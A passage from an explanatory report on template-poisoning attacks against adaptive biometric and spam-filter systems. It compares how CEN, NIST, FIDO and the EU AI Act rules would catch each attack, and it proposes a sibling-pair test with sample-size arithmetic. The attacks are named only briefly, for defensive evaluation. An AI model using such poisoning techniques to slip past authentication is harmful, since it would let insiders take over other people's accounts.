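The method also rates attacks by the effort they take, including the time and device access an attacker needs. In principle, that suits slow poisoning well, but an attack that takes ten sessions with somebody's phone would be rated as difficult even though it's easy for a partner who lives with the owner.

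The European standards body CEN has considered repeated testing of products. A working draft of its *European requirements for biometric products* contains a clause on continuous learning, with headings for the period between evaluations and for the procedure. Repeated testing makes most sense for a network that many people share, because the laboratory can examine the same network that customers use. If each phone has learned from a different owner, retesting the laboratory's phone cannot detect a poisoned template on someone else's.

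### Which rule would have caught each attack

The table sets the attacks from the earlier sections against the closest rule, including rules that don't legally apply to the product in question.

| Attack | Closest rule | Would it have caught the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed mixtures of two faces | NIST and FIDO checks for fakes | Probably, if the check recognised prints |
| Coloured glasses | FIDO tests with fakes | Only if the laboratory tried such glasses |
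| A relative who enters the passcode | None | No |
| Slow change of typing rhythm | NIST time limit on adaptation | Only if the limit ends all updates before the attack does |
| Dictionary messages sent to a mail filter | A change control plan with a fixed test set | Yes, before release |
| Spam that blocks one expected message | The same plan | No, unless the test set includes similar messages |
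| Malicious images in the victim's own batch | Article 15 of the AI Act | It requires protection where appropriate but prescribes no test |

Testing a fresh template would not have detected any of the attacks on templates, because the templates were all sound at enrolment. FIDO's test of a trained template would not have detected them either, because only the legitimate user trains the template in that test.

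FIDO's procedure would need few changes to measure poisoning. After the usual training, the laboratory could leave template updates on and give a second participant ten attempts, either wearing an agreed disguise or entering the owner's passcode after each failure. It would then count how often the device accepted the second participant without a disguise. Pairs of siblings would be the most informative. A product that passed might still fail against a cleverer attack, but the existing tests with fakes have the same limitation.

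The number of pairs would limit what such a test could prove. FIDO uses 15 people for its tests with fakes. If the attack failed on all of 15 pairs, FIDO's formula would show only that it succeeds against fewer than about 11% of owners (1.61/15). Lowering that limit below 1% would take more than 160 pairs.
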